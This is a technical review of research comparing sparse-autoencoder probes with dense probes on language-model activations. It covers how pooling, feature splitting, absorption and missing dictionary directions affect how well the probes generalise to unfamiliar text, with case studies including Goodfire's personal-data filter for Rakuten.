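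A last-token probe misses a brief signal if the model does not carry it forward. At the 1,024-token limit, probes that read a fixed position scored 0.068 to 0.218 below max-pooling. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* explains that a barely active SAE latent can fall below the SAE's threshold or out of the top $k$, which sets it to zero for one token before it returns. If this happens at the last token, a last-token probe also misses the latent, while the maximum is unaffected.

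Max-pooling also beat a detector that scores each token and averages the top 10% of scores. It did so in every short-answer and long-answer comparison, though by only 0.005 on one model's longest answers. The researchers think combining evidence from different parts of an answer helps, but it also produces false combinations when the parts are unrelated.

Boureau and colleagues reduced the dependence on length by replacing the maximum with $1-(1-\hat\alpha)^P$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the share of locations where a feature is active and $P$ is fixed. On photographs of 15 kinds of scene, this gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for the maximum and 69.8% for the average. For text, $P = 100$ would give short and long documents roughly the same value if a latent were equally common in both. But a latent active on one token in 10,000 would get a value of only about 0.01, so a brief warning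 sign in a very long document would be easy to miss.

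## How could the autoencoder harm generalisation without pooling?

When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on shifted text, SAE probes usually did worse than dense probes. Pooling cannot explain this, because both kinds of probe read only the last token. Pruning irrelevant latents helped little, so the researchers suspected that the relevant latents generalise poorly. This could happen if the dictionary has no latent for something the probe needs, if it has several narrow latents instead of a general one, or if its general latent misses some cases. Even a dictionary without these flaws will contain latents for spurious patterns.

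### Directions missing from the dictionary

A dense probe's score is the sum of a part that depends on the SAE's reconstruction and a part that depends on its error:

$$w \cdot x + b = \underbrace{(w \cdot \hat{x} + b)}_{\text{reconstructed part}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \hat{x})}_{\text{error part}}$$

An SAE probe has no access to the error part. Suppose that activations contain one direction for dangerous topics and another for a harmful purpose, but the SAE has a latent only for the topic. The two always occur together in the training text, so a dense probe gives each a weight of 2, with a bias of −2:

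| Prompt | Topic | Purpose | Reconstructed part | Error part | Dense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (training) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary question (training) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| "Count the words in this dangerous question" (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe on the topic latent separates the training prompts perfectly, but it gives the word-counting task the same score as the harmful request. The dense probe ranks them correctly because of the error part. This matches Smith and colleagues' results with probes on reconstructed activations.

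SAE training gives little weight to rare concepts. Leaving out a concept of strength $a$ that occurs on a share $p$ of training tokens adds about $pa^2$ to the average squared error. For example, a concept of strength 10 on one token in 100,000 adds 0.001, while a concept of strength 2 on one token in 100 adds 0.04. Training an SAE with limited capacity will therefore favour the weaker but more common concept. This harms a probe if the concept that was rare in the SAE's training data is common in the text the probe has to classify.

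Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many directions SAEs miss, using simulated activations for which they knew the true directions. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. In the more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions. The simulated directions occur independently of each other, and the researchers expect realistic correlations to make the task harder.

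Explained variance can be misleading in real models too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs for a Qwen model. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, mostly because a single direction accounted for nearly all of it, but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. This problem is unlikely to be what went wrong for Kantamneni or Smith. Both used Gemma Scope SAEs, and Delisle and Tan found that excluding the dominant direction hardly changes the unexplained share for those SAEs.

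### New combinations of familiar concepts

An SAE can also learn the wrong direction for a concept. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines test data that combine known concepts in new ways. Such data are difficult for dense probes too, because a language model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which would make the concepts' directions overlap.

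Take three concepts in two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. A probe should detect whether the first concept has a strength above 0.5. In the training data, the first concept occurs only with the second, and the second also occurs with the third. The first coordinate then works perfectly as a score: it equals the strength of the first concept when that concept is present, and is never positive otherwise. Now let the first concept occur with the third, at strengths of 0.8 and 0.9. The activation is

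$$0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.9\,(-0.6, -0.8) = (0.26,\, -0.72)$$

The first coordinate is only 0.26, so the probe misses the concept. The correct dictionary would solve the problem, because no other pair of these directions gives this activation with positive strengths.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger simulations of this kind, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. As an upper bound, they gave the correct dictionary to FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination for each activation. It reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. SAE probes had no consistent advantage over dense probes at any size, and more training data did not help them catch up. When they kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, results barely improved. They concluded that the main problem is the dictionary, whose directions are substantially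 wrong.

They also learned dictionaries with the search algorithm instead of an SAE. With up to 500 concepts, this method reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for dense probes, but it fell behind dense probes when there were many more concepts. The simulations therefore help explain why SAE probes have not generalised as well as researchers hoped, but not why dense probes often do better on real text, since dense probes also failed on new combinations.

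The researchers also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% for the dictionary learned by search, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a dense probe. This test used only familiar text, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. A corrigendum later added error estimates for the dense probe, replaced standard deviations with standard errors and corrected the table's highlighting, but left the paper's claims unchanged.

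### Concepts split across several latents

SAEs often divide a general concept among several narrower latents, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. A split by language or format especially harms a probe that has to work on unfamiliar text.

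Suppose that the direction $c$ stands for a harmful purpose, and that the directions $f_{\text{prose}}$ and $f_{\text{JSON}}$ stand for two formats (JSON is a format for structured data). All three are at right angles and have length 1. There are four kinds of prompt, and the SAE has a separate latent for each:

| Prompt | Activation | Active latent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, prose | $c + f_{\text{prose}}$ | "Harmful prose" |
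| Harmless, prose | $f_{\text{prose}}$ | "Harmless prose" |
| Harmful, JSON | $c + f_{\text{JSON}}$ | "Harmful JSON" |
| Harmless, JSON | $f_{\text{JSON}}$ | "Harmless JSON" |

An SAE probe trained on prose learns weights for the two prose latents. Neither is active on JSON, so every JSON prompt gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. A dense probe trained on the same prose learns the direction $c$, the only difference between the classes, and also works on JSON. A real case of such a split may be the latent for the English words "living room", which was not active on the French translation.

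The SAE in this example has no reconstruction error, so a dense probe on its reconstructions would also work on JSON. Such a probe weights each latent by the dot product of the probe's direction and the latent's decoder direction. For "harmful JSON" this is $c \cdot (c + f_{\text{JSON}}) = 1$, although the latent was never active in training. Splitting therefore harms probes trained on latents but not necessarily those trained on reconstructions, so splitting alone can't explain why Smith and colleagues' reconstruction probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Missing directions can explain this result.

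Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, suspected splitting when they tested probes for a more abstract concept, whether a language model could answer a question. They trained the probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages paired with questions they may or may not answer. They then tested the probes on four other collections: short questions in the same style, yes-or-no questions, equations that might contain an unknown variable, and questions about people who might or might not be famous.

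The experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 and SAEs with about 131,000 latents. All the probes read only the last token, so none of them used pooling. Most of the SAE probes used a single latent, and the main results used its value before the SAE sets small values to zero. Using the value after this step led to the same overall conclusions.

On SQuAD, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the dense probes about 0.9. Neither kind transferred reliably. At the later of the two layers tested, both did well on equations. A few latents matched the dense probe on the short questions, and some beat it on the questions about famous people, where it did badly. But the latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The dense probes' results on the new collections also varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples they were trained on.

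Every collection had at least one latent that classified it with over 80% accuracy. But at the earlier layer, training on SQuAD did not select the good latents for three of the other collections. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not transfer better than the best single latent. Heindrich and colleagues concluded that the usual way of selecting latents can fail even when suitable ones exist.

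The SAE may have split a general concept, or it may never have had one. A latent that activates on famous names can separate answerable from unanswerable questions about people without representing answerability itself, and a latent for undefined variables can do the same for equations. The dense probes' failures make this second explanation more plausible, because those probes used the whole activation and did not learn a reliable general direction either.

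### General latents with exceptions

In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive in cases that a more specific latent covers. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with "s" that is not active on "short" because "short" has its own latent. The general latent then has exceptions that are hard to predict from its description.

The penalty on active latents encourages this. Suppose that a text about influenza contains two concepts, infectious disease and influenza, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. With one latent per concept, two latents are active and their values add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same activation with a value of

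$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

Switching off the disease latent whenever influenza comes up can lower the penalty in an SAE that penalises the sum of the latents' values, and can leave room for another active latent in an SAE that limits their number. Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

The damage to a probe depends on how often the exceptions occur. Suppose the disease latent is never active on negative texts and is active on all positive texts except those about influenza. If 5% of the positive training texts are about influenza, the latent is active on the other 95% and has an AUC of 0.975. If 60% of the positive texts from a new source are about influenza, the latent is active on only 40% and its AUC falls to 0.70.

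Adding the influenza latent to the probe would fix this, but a small k-sparse probe may not include it. The influenza latent averages only 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.07, over the positive training texts, compared with 0.95 for the disease latent. Ranking latents by the difference in class averages would therefore put many others ahead of it. As with splitting, the reconstruction is intact in this example, so a dense probe trained on reconstructions could still learn the disease direction.

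### Clean latents for spurious patterns

A perfect dictionary would also contain latents for numbered lists, question marks and academic formatting. Sparse probes can be more vulnerable to such patterns than dense ones, because the L1 penalty tends to discard signals that seem redundant in training.

Suppose that every harmful training prompt contains both a numbered list and a dangerous topic, and no harmless prompt contains either. The list latent has a value of 4 when active, and the danger latent has a value of 2. To separate the classes by 4 points, a probe can put a weight of 1 on the list latent or a weight of 2 on the danger latent. An L1 penalty favours the smaller total weight, so the probe uses only the list latent. With an L2 penalty, the probe uses both, with a weight of 0.8 on the list latent and 0.4 on the danger latent.

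Now suppose that in new text, half of the prompts in each class contain a numbered list. The L1 probe's AUC falls to 0.5. The L2 probe scores harmful prompts 4.0 with a list and 0.8 without one, and harmless prompts 3.2 with a list and 0 without one, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If the danger latent had the larger values, the L1 probe would have kept that latent, and both probes would have ranked the new prompts perfectly.

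A separate latent for a spurious pattern is useful if someone knows to remove it. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures how cleanly an SAE separates two concepts. A classifier first learns to predict, say, a person's profession from text in which profession is correlated with gender. Researchers then set the latents for gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced text. An ordinary probe does not have this removal step.

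Selecting the latents that best predict the training labels can also pick ones that do not represent the concept at all. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each latent responded to a random direction, and training could adjust only its threshold and the decoder. The researchers classified texts by profession, sentiment, language and topic, using the best single latent out of about 74,000. With an L0 of 225, the SAE with the random encoder had an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Another version, with random decoder directions, matched the ordinary SAE. In the paper's headline comparison, the random baselines scored 0.69 and fully trained SAEs 0.72.

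The researchers' explanation is that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Good accuracy on familiar text is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents the right concept, and the expected advantage on unfamiliar text depended on latents doing so. The researchers did not test the latents on unfamiliar text, so the result doesn't show that ordinary SAE latents transfer as badly as random ones might.

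### Latents can change without much loss of accuracy

Latents can respond differently to new text without making a probe less accurate. Mei and Ma (2026) measured changes in both latents and probe accuracy in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They made small changes to 1,000 short prompts and compared the active latents before and after, using 27 SAEs for eight language models. They always read the latents at the last token of the same phrase, without pooling.

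In a separate experiment, they trained SAE probes to detect harmful prompts, using one SAE for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. They then made the same kinds of change to the test prompts without retraining the probes. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active both before and after a change, divided by the number active before, after or both. The table shows the average overlap across the 27 SAEs and the first set of prompts.

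| Change to the prompt | Overlap of active latents | AUC, Gemma | AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Unrelated text in front | 0.38 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| Competing task in front | 0.36 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Instruction to restate and answer the prompt | 0.39 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| Label or other format around the prompt | 0.38 | 0.935 | 0.915 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 0.933 | 0.907 |
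| A few words replaced | 0.78 | 0.938 | 0.919 |

Adding context or changing the format deactivated nearly half of the originally active latents and activated a similar number of others, but the AUC never fell by more than 0.015. The size of the change in latents was also a poor predictor of the drop in AUC. On Llama, extra punctuation changed far fewer latents than a competing task did but lowered the AUC about as much.

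Many of the changes in latents are probably legitimate, since an added sentence should activate some new latents on later tokens. When Mei and Ma stopped a small Pythia model from attending to the added text, the largest changes in its latents shrank by more than 90%. Much of the change therefore starts in the language model's activations, where it can also affect dense probes.

The probes' decisions were less stable than their AUCs. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of predictions changed, because the threshold stayed fixed while the scores shifted. On Gemma, added context and new formats raised the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts by about 0.35 relative to the smaller edits. Such a shift can cause false alarms without lowering the AUC. Restoring about 20 strongly affected latents to their original values corrected roughly 72% of the errors on changed prompts.

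A k-sparse probe may do worse than these results suggest. Mei and Ma's probes gave non-zero weights to 415 and 862 latents, so changes in different latents could partly cancel out, whereas a probe with 16 latents depends much more on each one. The edits were also mild compared with a new language or text source. The main experiments have no dense probe for comparison, so they don't show whether the SAE made the probes more or less stable.

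In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, then added a typo to every word of the input text. The number of different latents active at least once in a text rose by nearly 30%, although the texts stayed the same length. A max-pooled probe would receive all these extra latents as input. But the experiment did not measure a probe's accuracy, so it does not show that the extra latents cause errors.

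### Which flaws could better training remove?

In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better SAE improves probes on unfamiliar text. While collecting activations to train the SAE, they replaced a random 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis. This breaks up words that usually occur together, which should make a specific latent less likely to absorb a general one.

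They then trained probes on the eight tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' distribution-shift experiment. Masking raised the average AUC on shifted text by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and by 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but dense probes still did better. Absorption also decreased, with the score rising from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma, on a scale where 100 is best.

Less absorption may have caused the improvement, but masking also trains the SAE on disrupted text, which could help with unfamiliar text for other reasons. The researchers ran this test only at an L0 of 20, where absorption was worst. At an L0 of 160, the scores without masking were already 97.4 and 99.2. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with an L0 of 114 for their shifted text, so absorption may have been a smaller problem there, although their dictionary was much wider.

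Jin and colleagues address splitting and absorption with a penalty computed over many activations at once. Suppose a concept occurs in two texts with strength 1. The usual L1 penalty is 2 whether one latent covers both texts or two latents cover one each. The new penalty takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations, then adds the results across latents. This gives $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ for one latent and $1 + 1 = 2$ for two, so the penalty favours using the same latent in both texts. It applies only to latents with similar directions, since otherwise it would merge unrelated concepts. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

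Missing directions are harder to fix. A wider dictionary has room for more of them, but *HiPACE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that absorption gets worse as width increases. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which preserves general latents. But they were among the three designs that found only 7–9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' realistic simulation, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues were already using them. Training on more relevant text makes the needed concepts more common, so the SAE is more likely to learn them. This helped Smith and colleagues, but most of the loss on reconstructions remained.

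Improving the dictionary will not stop a probe from using spurious patterns. An SAE is trained without labels, so nothing in its training indicates which patterns will stop predicting the label in text from another source. Researchers have to supply that information, either by training the probe on more varied text or by inspecting the latents it uses and removing those that should not matter.

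## When do sparse autoencoder probes generalise better than dense probes?

In some experiments, SAE probes have done better than dense probes on unfamiliar text. The clearest case comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. In 2025 they built a filter that finds personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. After training on synthetic text, their SAE probes kept more of their accuracy on real messages than dense probes did. The filter does no pooling, so this is evidence about SAEs but not about max-pooled probes.

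### Personal data in real messages

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages before processing them. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the probes only on English and Japanese messages written by a language model. The probes use activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta that runs alongside the agent's main model. The SAE learned its 32,768 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in an activation, from web text in both languages.

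The probes labelled each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. The team tried logistic regression and two classifiers made of many decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). A random forest worked best on latents and XGBoost worked best on activations, so the main comparison uses a different classifier for each. In Goodfire's results, the SAE probe also beat a random forest on activations.

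Even the matched comparison may favour the SAE probe, because decision trees work better on latents than on activations, as Bricken and colleagues had found. The reported results do not include the usual dense probe, logistic regression on activations. The closest alternative reported is an attention probe on activations, which ends in a linear classifier. It transferred better than the tree-based dense probes but not as well as the SAE probe.

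The team tested the probes on synthetic messages like the training data, on a mixture that included synthetic messages closer in format to real ones, and on real messages. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

The main metric was recall, the share of personal items that a probe finds. For an exact match, the probe must get the item's boundaries right. For a partial match, it only has to mark at least half of the item's tokens as some kind of personal data. If a probe marks nine tokens of a ten-token address, it gets a partial match but not an exact one. Recall ignores false alarms, and a probe that marked every token as personal data would have perfect partial-match recall. Goodfire therefore also reports F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged items that are correct:

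$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than both the dense probes and the attention probes, and its lead over the dense probes was larger. Goodfire shows these results as graphs. The 96% F1 it quotes for the SAE probe comes from a different comparison, in which the same Llama model scored only 51% when the researchers asked it to find the personal data itself.

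One of the attention probes used SAE latents instead of activations, and it also did worse on real messages than the random forest on latents. So using an SAE was not enough for good transfer, and the choice of classifier probably mattered too.

An SAE wasn't necessary for good transfer either. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the task, and it equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial matches. Goodfire's case for probes is that a company already running one can add others cheaply, without retraining a model each time.

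Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. Its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, lists the company's Ember platform as the service provided and advertises "best-in-class recall", although DeBERTa had higher partial-match recall. But Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in an early 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that probes on raw activations had done better than SAE probes "in many cases" when the company tried to detect things such as hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

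### Why did Goodfire get a different result?

Goodfire suggests four possible reasons: the lack of pooling, the smaller dictionary, the Japanese text and the size of the shift.

Goodfire's researchers contrast their token-level task with the whole-prompt tasks of Kantamneni and Smith, which they say used max-pooled SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues max-pooled latents only on in-distribution text. Neither Goodfire nor Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents on out-of-distribution text, yet the two groups got opposite results there, so pooling can't explain the difference. Goodfire's description fits the work of Smith and colleagues better, but they found that reading one fixed token worked about as well as max-pooling.

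Token-level labels could still help by removing many spurious correlations from the training data. Suppose every synthetic message containing an address opens with "Dear support team". A probe trained with one label per message could learn to detect the greeting. Token-level labels prevent this because they mark the greeting's tokens as "none". Dense probes get the same benefit, so this may explain why the SAE probe transferred well, but not why it transferred better than the dense probes.

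The argument about dictionary size is that larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower latents. Goodfire's SAE had eight latents per dimension, whereas the one that Kantamneni and colleagues used for shifted text had about 37. This is plausible, but Goodfire's own Japanese-only experiment used an SAE with 32 latents per dimension, and the SAE probe still beat the dense probe. (That experiment used familiar text, so splitting may have done little harm.)

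The evidence on language is mixed. On text like the training data, Goodfire's SAE probes beat dense probes in Japanese and in English and Japanese combined, but not in English alone. The Japanese experiment also used another version of Llama and a different type of SAE, so language was not the only difference. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tested three tasks in other languages, and dense probes did better there, although Goodfire describes earlier work as English-only. Those probes had to transfer from English to a language absent from their training data, whereas Goodfire trained both its probes and its SAE on data that included Japanese.

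Goodfire also suggests that its shift from synthetic to real text was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. That may be true, but a large shift doesn't reliably favour SAE probes, as the French version of the "living room" task showed.

The kind of shift may matter more than its size. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on other kinds of images. With the image model DINOv2, adding an SAE raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen to be difficult, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artwork. Across three image models and four shifted test sets, adding an SAE improved accuracy in five of twelve cases. These results may not carry over to text.

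In the Latent Space interview, Deng gave noise in the Rakuten data as a further explanation. She said SAEs extract more meaningful signals from noisy data because they learn without labels, and that SAE probes had not had this advantage when Goodfire had good datasets. Goodfire tested something similar by corrupting between 1% and 50% of the training data, and SAE probes generally did better than dense ones, even in English.

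However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no benefit on average when labels were wrong. The type of error may explain this. Goodfire swapped the label for one kind of personal data with the label for another, for example by labelling part of a phone number as an address, but never labelled personal data as "none", so a probe could still learn what counts as personal data. In a yes-or-no task, every wrong label turns a positive example into a negative one or the reverse.

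### Max-pooled latents on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI did use max-pooling, and they recommend SAE probes over dense ones in some circumstances. Their SAE for GPT-4o keeps 64 latents active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of the model's pretraining text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat. To build a probe, they took the 1,000 max-pooled latents whose averages differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The main dense baseline was a logistic regression on the last token's activation.

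On familiar text, the max-pooled SAE probes did better than this baseline at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. They did worse on film reviews when there were few training examples. An SAE probe that used only the last token did better on the reviews, so Tillman and Mossing attribute the worse result to pooling rather than to the SAE. They suggest that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise.

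They also tested what they call prompted probing. They added a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and put a dense probe on the last token of the combined text. This needed fewer training examples than SAE probing and generalised well, but the language model has to process the text again along with the question. An SAE probe can reuse activations the model computed anyway. They therefore advise considering SAE probes when there is plenty of training data and no computing power to spare for prompting.

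This advice rests mostly on the results on familiar text. It also depends on the baseline, because the SAE probe used every token and the unprompted dense probe used only one. Tillman and Mossing found that both averaging and max-pooling raw activations made dense probes worse. They did not try attention pooling, which removed much of the SAE probes' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

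To test generalisation to unfamiliar text, they trained harassment and violence probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and conversations with several turns, though they describe the direction inconsistently. Max-pooled SAE probes generalised worse than last-token dense probes in two of these four tests. The gap was clearest when the language changed and smaller when the format changed.

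The researchers measured generalisation by comparing probes that did equally well on familiar text. They varied the amount of training data and plotted each probe's AUC on unfamiliar text against its AUC on familiar text. On this measure, a probe can generalise worse and still be the better choice. Suppose that with 500 training examples, an SAE probe has an AUC of 0.95 on familiar text and 0.90 on unfamiliar text, while a dense probe has 0.92 and 0.89. The SAE probe is better on both. But if the dense probe reaches 0.95 and 0.92 with 2,000 examples, it counts as generalising better, because it has a higher AUC on unfamiliar text when both probes have 0.95 on familiar text.

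The transfer tests were also small enough that small differences in their results could be due to chance. The whole test set for harassment had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, and each transfer test used only part of it. Even with all the passages, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.018.

### Summed latents across languages

Other researchers have reported that SAE probes transfer from one language to another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection with three Gemma 2 models. They added up each latent over the text and then replaced the sum with 1 or 0:

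$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t z_{t,j} > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a latent is always above 1 when it is active, this rule records whether the latent was active anywhere in the text, and applying the same threshold to the maximum would give the same result. The two rules differ for weak, repeated activations. A latent with a value of 0.3 on five tokens has a sum of 1.5, which becomes 1, but its maximum of 0.3 would become 0. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarising hurt, but they applied the threshold to maxima, so they did not test quite the same method.

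Gallifant and colleagues use "max-pooling" to mean keeping the 20 or 50 largest latents on each token before summing. The term can be confusing because they don't take a maximum over tokens.

On text similar to their training data, the SAE probes often beat both a classifier based on word counts and a dense probe on the last token. As in the GPT-4o study, the SAE probes used the whole text while the dense probe used only one token, so their advantage over the dense probe could come from the SAE or from using more tokens.

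To test transfer, the researchers trained probes to detect toxic text in English and tried them on other languages. The table gives F1 scores for the 9-billion-parameter base model. The last column is calculated from the paper's measure of overlap between the 20 most important latents in English and in the other language.

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Important latents shared with English |
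|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | About 8 of 20 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | About 7 of 20 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | About 4 of 20 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | About 2 of 20 |

Training on English instead of the test language lowered F1 by 0.19 on average. The loss was smaller for languages that shared more of the important latents with English. This is consistent with transfer depending on latents that respond to the same concept in both languages, but four languages are too few to establish this.

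In Gallifant and colleagues' comparison at three layers of two models, SAE probes transferred about as well as dense probes, even though the SAE probes used every token. The scores are well below those for training and testing on one language, so they apparently include transfer between languages. On text in its original language, the SAE probes' F1 was between 0.013 lower and 0.014 higher than the dense probes', and the average difference was close to zero.

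The paper also discusses transfer between models. Gallifant and colleagues used latents from a 2-billion-parameter model to predict whether a larger chat model would answer a question correctly. This worked nearly as well as using the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. However, each classifier was trained and tested on latents from the same model, so no probe was transferred between models. The paper lists robustness to changes of domain as future work.

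Another of their findings supports Goodfire's argument about dictionary size. Wider SAEs made worse probes in every configuration they tried, and performance dropped most when they did not binarise the latents. However, they measured this on familiar text.

### Max-pooled latents across datasets

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the transfer of a max-pooled SAE probe can depend on its training data. They looked for claims in a language model's answer that the supplied documents do not support. They max-pooled the latents over the answer and kept the 1,000 most informative about the label. Their classifier adds up the latents' contributions, as logistic regression does, but learns a curve for each latent instead of a single weight.

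The researchers trained this probe on one collection of answers and tested it on others. These are the AUCs for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Training collection | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The probe trained on RAGTruth came within about 0.03 of the probes trained on the other two collections, but the probe trained on AggreFact was close to chance on RAGTruth. The pattern was the same with a larger Llama 2 model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety in RAGTruth, which includes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, while the other collections each cover a single task. The collections differ in other ways too, but these results show that probes on max-pooled latents can transfer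 well.

The transfer tests do not show whether the SAE helped, because they included no dense probe for comparison. On familiar text, latents and raw activations gave similar accuracy when the classifier used many inputs, but latents did better when it used few. Max-pooling latents also beat reading the last token on all three RAGTruth tasks, by 0.016 to 0.073 AUC.

### How the tests differ

Goodfire's study is the only one of these four in which SAE probes clearly generalised better than dense probes. It is also the only one with a label for every token, and the only one in which the SAE probe and the main dense probe used the same tokens. In the studies by Tillman and Gallifant, the SAE probes used more of the text than the dense probes but still had no consistent advantage on unfamiliar text.

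| Study | Change from training to test text | Pooling in the SAE probe | Dense baseline on shifted text | Label applies to | SAE probe compared with dense probe on shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Synthetic to real messages | None | Decision trees on each token; attention probe | Each token | Better |
| Tillman and Mossing | English to other languages; single messages and conversations | Maximum | Last token | Whole passage | Worse in two of four tests |
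| Gallifant and colleagues | One language to another | Sum, then 1 or 0 | Last token | Whole text | About equal |
| Xiong and colleagues | One collection of answers to another | Maximum | None | Whole answer | Not compared |

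## Which experiments separate pooling from the autoencoder?

A fair test has to vary pooling and the autoencoder independently. Researchers would train four probes on the same labelled texts, two on the model's activations and two on the autoencoder's latents. In each pair, one probe would use only the last token and the other would max-pool over the whole text. Researchers would then test all four probes on held-out text and on out-of-distribution text.

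### Losses and their interaction

For a probe with input $r$ (activations or latents) and reading method $p$ (last token or maximum), the OOD loss is the fall in AUC between the two kinds of text:

$$L_{r,p} = \text{AUC}^{\text{held-out}}_{r,p} - \text{AUC}^{\text{OOD}}_{r,p}$$

The interaction is the extra loss that max-pooling causes for latents, minus the extra loss it causes for activations:

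$$I = (L_{\text{lat,max}} - L_{\text{lat,last}}) - (L_{\text{act,max}} - L_{\text{act,last}})$$

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Probe | Held-out AUC | OOD AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, last token | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Activations, max-pooled | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Latents, last token | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Latents, max-pooled | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Max-pooling adds 0.04 to the dense probe's loss, and switching from activations to latents adds 0.03 to the last-token probe's loss. If these effects were additive, the max-pooled SAE probe would lose 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.13. It actually loses 0.18, so the interaction is 0.05. In this example, max-pooling increases the loss more for the SAE probe than for the dense probe.

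Comparing only the last-token dense probe with the max-pooled SAE probe would show a difference of 0.12, which could come from either pooling or the autoencoder. Tillman and Mossing made this comparison in their transfer tests on GPT-4o. Adding a last-token SAE probe would show that pooling lowers the SAE probe's performance by 0.09, but a pooled dense probe is also needed to show how much of that loss pooling would cause without an SAE.

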